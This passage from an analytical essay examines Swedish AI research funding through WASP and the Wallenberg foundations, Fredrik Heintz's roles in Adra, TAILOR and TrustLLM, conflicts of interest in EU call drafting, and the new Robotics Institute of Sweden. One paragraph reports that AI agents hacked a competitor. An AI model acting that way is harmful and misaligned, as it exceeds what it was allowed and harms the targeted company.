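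The Commission took part throughout, so it helped write the advice it would receive. It also paid for some of the work through the EU project Adra-e, in which Linköping University was responsible for the report on the process. Involving the Commission makes sense, because an agenda that ignored what it could fund would be useless, and officials can learn a lot from the discussions. But its involvement makes it hard to tell whose wishes the final text expresses.

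Heintz, Belbachir and Curry (2026), in *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027*, a revised version, keep to six big tickets:

- technological foundations
- effective and trustworthy general-purpose systems
- shared data and models
- robots with embodied intelligence
- AI, data and robotics for the sciences
- tools for complying with the law

They also present the agenda as closely aligned with RAISE, the programme that two of CAIRNE's founders, Hoos and Irgens, dismiss in the press as no substitute for a CERN. Yet Irgens is in the agenda's reference group and CAIRNE is one of Adra's founders, so the association is evidently helping to carry out a policy that two of its founders criticise.

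### The "entirely new call"

Heintz also leads an Adra working group on Cluster 4, the part of Horizon Europe that covers digital technology, industry and space. In September 2023 he told WASP that in the current round "we received an entirely new call based on what we believed was needed". He added that anyone who wants influence in Brussels must adapt to its processes and always be available, which favours researchers who have the time.

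He did not name the call, but the date suggests it was part of the 2023–24 work programme. The Commission adopted that programme before the first draft of the 2025–27 agenda went out, so the agenda can't have been the route. *Strategic orientation towards an AI, Data, Robotics roadmap 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2023) lists several of the programme's topics: grand challenges in AI, efficient trustworthy AI, explainable and robust AI, and natural language understanding.

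At least two topics have a visible link to the partnership. CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI* shows that one has the partnership's name in its title. Slides from an information day, hosted by the Greek documentation centre EKT, name the partnership as the key group driving another. These links show that the topics fall within the partnership's field, but they don't establish that Adra invented them, so the new call remains unidentified.

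Heintz has also won money from Cluster 4. GSI's *TrustLLM* lists his language model project under a 2023 call in that cluster, with a grant period from November 2023 to October 2026. Linköping University (2023) put the grant at about SEK 70 million. Language was one of the subjects in the work programme, so he may have advised on the topic under which TrustLLM was later funded. But nothing links his remark to that topic in particular, so it doesn't show that he helped to write a call for himself.

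### When applicants advise on calls

The general problem doesn't depend on which call it was. Adra's members recommend what the money should be for, and they include universities, institutes and companies that will apply for it. This can skew the results even if everyone acts in good faith, because experts tend to believe that their own subject is important.

Several safeguards exist. The Commission decides what goes into the work programme, and national governments comment on drafts. In Sweden, the innovation agency Vinnova and the national space agency help the government prepare its comments, and Vinnova has appointed a reference group to help. Adra consults publicly on its agenda, organisations outside Adra can apply to the calls, and independent experts score the proposals.

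The scoring protects against favouritism between applicants, but it can't correct a topic that already suits some of them, because the experts have to judge each proposal against the text of the call. The drafting stage is therefore the important one, and Adra's checks overlap at that stage. Heintz and his colleagues say that outside contributors keep the agenda objective, and they count representatives of the EU's AI networks as outsiders. Heintz was coordinating one of those networks, TAILOR, and told WASP that it had indirect influence through Adra. Five of the ten people in the reference group that advised the editors also sat on the board that approved the editors' work. Three of those five, Jon Agirre Ibarbia, Freek Bomhof and Christophe Leroux, also contributed to the big tickets.

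Advisers with no interest at all would be hard to find, since most people who know enough about a research field work in it. The Commission required people who applied to the AI HLEG in a personal capacity to declare their interests. For research calls, a public record of who proposed each topic would be at least as useful, and readers could use it to quickly answer the question about Heintz's new call.

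### What Heintz has argued for

Heintz has been fairly consistent on funding. In 2018 he wanted broad investment, and by 2021 he was asking for long-term funding and a "lighthouse" centre, which is close to CLAIRE's hub. In September 2026 he and four Swedish colleagues published *A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare* in an orthopaedics journal. Healthcare had also been his example in 2018. The paper's emphasis on sovereignty also fits the agenda of Adra, which treats dependence on foreign technology as a threat to Europe.

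He is pragmatic about ethics. At a TrustLLM seminar in 2025, he listed privacy, copyright, factual accuracy and openness among the challenges, then told the audience that "perfect is the enemy of good" (Linköping University, 2025). Metzinger would probably have considered this an excuse, but it is also a fair description of the job for someone who has to deliver a language model by a fixed date.

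*Svensk professor om AI-risken* (Söderlund, 2026) reports Heintz's reaction after AI agents hacked a competitor and the heads of some American AI companies called for a slowdown. Heintz judged the risk that AI will wipe out humanity to be low but impossible to exclude. He was more concerned that some models are unpredictable and that outsiders have very little insight into them, and he wanted more independent evaluators to examine AI systems.

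He gave no probability, and "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, which would require very different policies. Outside evaluation makes sense at either figure because it also helps check whether the estimate is right. His position is close to Metzinger's in 2019. Metzinger conceded that the long-term scenarios were very unlikely but said they should not be ignored, and the expert group reduced them to a footnote.

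## What Wallenberg funding did for Swedish groups in Europe

When the Commission picked TAILOR in March 2020, Heintz told Linköping University that the investment in WASP had been "one important factor" in the leading role that Sweden and Linköping were getting. In September 2023 he told WASP that the programme "clearly enables" Linköping to take part in such projects. "There is trust," he said, and "they" (presumably the Commission and possible partners) "know that we will be able to handle it."

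He was running the WASP Graduate School when he made both statements, and WASP published the second on its own site, so he was unlikely to understate its role. But few people were better placed to know, and "one important factor" is a modest claim. WASP could have helped by giving its leaders practice in running large programmes, paying for research while they did coordination work, recruiting people with good European contacts, or providing computing power.

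### Practice in running a network

By March 2020 the graduate school had more than 250 doctoral students. Heintz had to organise courses, trips and stays abroad for people at several universities, which is close to what the coordinator of a research network does. He said in 2023 that knowledge gained in WASP was "extremely valuable" for running TAILOR. Like WASP, TAILOR paid for research stays abroad and ran summer schools, but such schemes are common in European research, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Heintz took them from WASP.

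WASP says in its ten-year report that it looked for managers who had already coordinated large collaborations, so it partly gathered skills that Sweden already had. Heintz is a better example of someone who learned on the job, since he had finished his PhD only six years before he took over the school.

### Who paid for the research

Heintz told WASP that coordinating an EU project isn't directly rewarding scientifically and can leave researchers with administrative costs because EU and university rules differ. He gained contacts and access to new settings. A researcher with no other funding would find it hard to coordinate a project on those terms.

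Heintz had plenty of other funding. Linköping University's profile of him lists a funder or programme for most of his doctoral students, and at least nine of these students were in his group at some point during TAILOR. Seven had Wallenberg money, either from WASP or directly from KAW, and two of those seven were joint students with Saab. The innovation agency Vinnova funded one and TrustLLM another. The profile lists none of his doctoral students or postdocs under TAILOR. Heintz also had a personal KAW grant of SEK 6 million for 2019 to 2024, which covered all of TAILOR's lifetime.

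This is the best evidence for the claim because it doesn't depend on opinions of WASP. Wallenberg money kept a research group going while its leader spent much of his time on a network that could not have funded one. The labels are rough, though, and TAILOR did contribute to some of the group's work, including the artificial patient records. Heintz might also have accepted TAILOR without WASP, since Sweden has other funders and he might have coordinated the network with a smaller group.

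The programme's overall size points the same way. At the start of 2022, WASP's *Industrial PHD 2022* (2022) gave a budget of SEK 5.5 billion over 15 years. At the exchange rate of the time, about 10.2 kronor to the euro, that comes to:

5,500 million ÷ 15 ≈ SEK 367 million a year ≈ EUR 36 million a year

TAILOR had about EUR 3 million a year for twenty countries. WASP had roughly twelve times as much for Sweden alone, or about nine times as much counting only KAW's SEK 4.2 billion share of the budget.

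With that much money at home, a Swedish group could afford to coordinate a European network but had little financial reason to. A WASP professor who only wanted to pay for more doctoral students would have done better to apply to WASP. Heintz must have wanted something else from Europe, such as the contacts he mentioned or influence over what the EU funds, and WASP deserves little credit for that.

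### Virginia Dignum in Umeå

The clearest case outside Linköping is Virginia Dignum, who had helped to keep long-term risks out of the EU expert group's guidelines. In October 2018, Hansson's *New professor with focus on ethical and societal impact of AI* introduced her as one of the first professors WASP had recruited. By then she already had her seat on the expert group, was still associated with the technical university in Delft, and belonged to a Dutch AI alliance. WASP is unlikely to have got her the seat. More probably, her reputation earned her both the seat and the professorship.

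Later developments in Umeå are easier to credit to WASP. Dignum's group there had four members in 2018 and expected to grow to about twelve. Umeå became a partner in HumanE-AI-Net, one of TAILOR's sister networks, and Dignum leads its work package on ethics and responsible AI, according to Umeå University's *Escaped the war in Ukraine now develops AI methods to stop disinformation*. WASP's ten-year report attributes the growth of human-centred AI research at Umeå since 2017 primarily to WASP funding and recruitment.

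If Dignum had stayed in Delft, she would probably have led something similar there, so her move may have brought little benefit to Europe as a whole. It did give Sweden a leading role in a second EU network.

She has since become closely tied to the Wallenberg foundations. The European Commission's *Virginia Dignum* describes her as director of WASP-HS, WASP's sister programme. Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation, says that she became a Wallenberg Scholar in 2024, advises the foundations on AI policy and is a fellow of ELLIS.

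### Two guest professors

Luc De Raedt and Hector Geffner came to Sweden part-time and kept their chairs abroad. De Raedt, a professor in Leuven, has worked throughout his career on combining learning with reasoning, the idea TAILOR was also based on. He became a Wallenberg Guest Professor at Örebro in January 2020, and he says in WASP's *Luc De Raedt* that the programme's support let him start a group there on this subject.

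That September, *WP 4* (De Raedt, 2020) presented TAILOR's programme for joining logic, probability, neural networks and constraints, along with the research communities behind them. De Raedt had known the Örebro researchers for years before his Wallenberg post, so WASP did not create his connection to the Swedish-led network. *Luc de Raedt* (Harradine, 2020) reports that he first visited them in 2014 and then worked with them in an EU-funded project.

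Geffner specializes in planning, the branch of AI that deals with working out a course of action in advance. WASP recruited him from Barcelona in 2019, according to WASP's *Meet Hector Geffner*, and he joined Heintz's department at Linköping part-time. In September 2020 he led the session on acting at TAILOR's first workshop. Having him in the same department may have helped Heintz put the network together, but TAILOR would have wanted a planning expert of his standing anyway. WASP now counts him among its alumni.

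TAILOR (2020) names twelve organisers of that workshop. Three of them, Heintz, De Raedt and Geffner, held WASP posts, which is a lot for one national programme. But De Raedt and Geffner are listed under Leuven and Barcelona, so only Heintz represented a Swedish university. None of the 35 programme committee members came from a Swedish institution. WASP was well connected among TAILOR's leaders, but the rest of Swedish AI research was almost absent.

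Both guest professors suggest that WASP was well regarded abroad. De Raedt said in 2020 that other parts of Europe, including Flanders, were watching it. He had just accepted a post from WASP, but he also worked in Flanders and would have known what people there were saying.

### Berzelius

KAW donated the money for Berzelius, the supercomputer on which the Linköping group ran its work on patient records. In WASP's report, Jan-Ingvar Jönsson, the vice-chancellor of Linköping University, says the university acquired Berzelius to support WASP research and that it led to other large investments in computing. Berzelius clearly helped Swedish researchers, but nothing suggests that it helped any of them join a European network.

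Language models need a lot of computing, so the Berzelius supercomputer may have made Linköping a more attractive coordinator for TrustLLM. The project still depended on machines elsewhere. Helmholtz's *EU Project TrustLLM* (2024) gives a key role to the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, which works on training the models efficiently. Heintz also lists a TrustLLM grant from EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body.

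WASP may have helped TrustLLM more through GPT-SW3, the Nordic language model that a WASP research arena had trained with AI Sweden and others. AI Sweden then joined TrustLLM and says its job there is to process the training data and to develop and train the models. Its work on GPT-SW3 was an obvious qualification for that job, though WASP was only one of several partners behind the model.

### Two Swedish partners out of 54

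TAILOR's membership gives little sign that WASP funding helped Swedish groups in general join European networks. TAILOR had two Swedish partners, compared with eight each from Germany and Italy. The official list of participants, CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*, shows that the two were Linköping and the engineering company ABB in Västerås. Chalmers, KTH, Lund and Umeå all had WASP funding, but none of them was a partner.

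Large countries naturally have more partners, so it is fairer to compare the numbers with population:

| Country | TAILOR partners | Population in 2020, millions | Partners per 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 6 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Sweden | 2 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| Czechia | 2 | 10.7 | 1.9 |
| Belgium | 2 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| Italy | 8 | 59.6 | 1.3 |
| Germany | 8 | 83.2 | 1.0 |

On this measure, Sweden did better than Germany and Italy, about as well as Czechia and Belgium, and far worse than the Netherlands. Neither Czechia nor Belgium had a private programme like WASP, which Dignum called unique in Europe for its size.

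There are reasons not to make too much of this. Sweden has two partners, so one more or less would change its figure by half. Heintz wanted all of Europe in the network and could hardly have filled it with Swedish partners. ABB has WASP ties too, since it employs industrial doctoral students from the programme and houses WASP's robotics arena in Västerås. Still, there is no sign of a general Swedish advantage in the numbers.

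WASP's foreign contacts lean towards the United States, so the programme probably made it easier for many researchers to build ties there than in the EU. Only one of its nine partner institutions abroad is in the EU. WASP reports that its graduates who go abroad as postdocs are most concentrated at American universities such as MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. ETH Zurich stands out among European universities, but it is also outside the EU.

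Heintz believes he was invited to apply to the expert group partly because he directed the WASP Graduate School and partly because he chaired the Swedish AI Society, an association of AI researchers that is not part of WASP. He was also in charge of local arrangements for a large international AI conference in Stockholm in 2018, a job that involves contact with much of the field.

A rise in Swedish success in the EU's AI calls after 2015, compared with similar countries, would be better evidence, but WASP's figures don't show whether there was one. The programme counts 94 significant grants that its recruits, faculty and managers won from 2016 to 2024 on top of their WASP funds. That total combines EU-funded grants from the European Research Council with grants from Swedish funders, including KAW. A second KAW grant to a WASP professor would therefore count towards the total, which doesn't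 show how many grants came from the EU.

### TrustLLM

TrustLLM, which began ten months before TAILOR ended, had eleven partners. Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company and one of the eleven, names Linköping and AI Sweden, two German institutes (Fraunhofer and Jülich), the Alexandra Institute in Denmark, NTNU in Norway, TNO in the Netherlands and the University of Iceland among the others. The budget was EUR 7 million over three years:

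7,000,000 ÷ 11 ÷ 3 ≈ EUR 212,000 per partner per year

That is nearly four times TAILOR's average, and enough to employ people. Heintz's profile lists three doctoral students and a postdoc under TrustLLM.

One of the project's main aims was factual accuracy. In his 2024 slides, Heintz separates fixed facts, such as which company invented a technique, from facts that change. His example is the footballer Ronaldo, who played for Real Madrid in 2017 and for Juventus in 2018. A model trained on text from both years has to match each club to the right date. One remedy the project worked on is retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents before it answers.

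The plans were ambitious. According to the project summary on GSI, the models were to be on an unprecedented scale and to use more text than any earlier European AI. CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe* covers the results up to April 2025. The partners had trained a model with 7.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on 2.3 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, from 17 variants of the Germanic languages. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per parameter per token:

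6 × 7.8 billion × 2.3 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ operations

The same rule gives about three times as much for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The partners' model was therefore small for its time, though they trained it on a great deal of text.

The partners report that it did better than models such as Llama-2 7B, which Meta had released in July 2023. Llama-2 7B was about the same size but trained mostly on English, so beating it at Germanic languages almost two years later was the least one could expect. In the same report, the partners list only conference papers and journal articles as results beyond the state of the art so far. Linköping had introduced the project in 2023 as work towards a ChatGPT for European languages, and it fell well short of that.

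Some of the smaller products may turn out to be more useful. EuroEval, a testing platform, uses the same seven kinds of task in eight languages, so developers can compare models in languages other than English. The partners also made adapters for Icelandic and Faroese. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that improves a model in one language without retraining all of it. CORDIS lists a Faroese question-answering data set among the publications. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for work on Faroese, which has fewer than 100,000 speakers, so this is a good use of public money. The products also include practical tools such as BijsluiterBot, for medical information, and Svarkur, for questions in Icelandic.

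Before it joined, Miðeind had worked with OpenAI to improve that company's models in Icelandic, Helmholtz reports. This is probably the quickest way to get a good model for a small language, but it leaves the speakers dependent on an American company, which Heintz and Adra want to avoid.

TrustLLM is weaker evidence for WASP's influence than TAILOR. By 2023 Linköping had been running TAILOR, a large European project, for three years, so it no longer needed to point to a Swedish programme as proof that it could run one. WASP may have helped Linköping win the TAILOR grant, which then helped it win the grant for TrustLLM.

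### The Robotics Institute of Sweden

On 2 December 2026 Linköping University announced that it would host the Robotics Institute of Sweden and that Heintz would lead it. Vinnova and the Swedish Research Council, both public bodies, are giving the institute SEK 425 million over five years and may extend the funding for another five. That is SEK 85 million (about EUR 8 million) a year, more than twice TAILOR's annual budget.

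Linköping University's *LiU leads cluster of excellence in robotics and AI* (2026) explains that the researchers want robots that can detect when something is about to go wrong and recover. Heintz says that robots can already learn new tasks but are unreliable "because they don't know when they're wrong". The delivery drone that has to estimate how uncertain its altitude is poses the same problem, but these robots will work in mines, forests, construction sites and factories. The institute will also study who is responsible when a robot fails and how to apply the AI Act in practice.

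The consortium's eight universities are exactly the eight that have WASP partnerships or affiliated groups, although its money is neither European nor from Wallenberg. Eleven years of shared courses, projects and students would have made a joint application much easier for them to write. But WASP chose these universities because they were already strong, and anyone assembling a national robotics institute would approach them first.

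The institute is therefore better evidence of WASP's effect in Sweden than of its effect in Europe. It also shows how a private donor can affect public spending without asking for anything. KAW built up certain fields and groups, and those groups then had the best record when the state opened a competition.

In 2026, Heintz won two other Swedish grants, each of SEK 60 million over about five years, for centres on drone swarms and on AI that can withstand cyberattacks. He also joined the scientific panel that advises the Commission's AI Office, while remaining co-director of WASP and vice president at Adra. Each of these posts probably makes the next one easier to get. His record in Europe may now help WASP's reputation as much as WASP once helped his.
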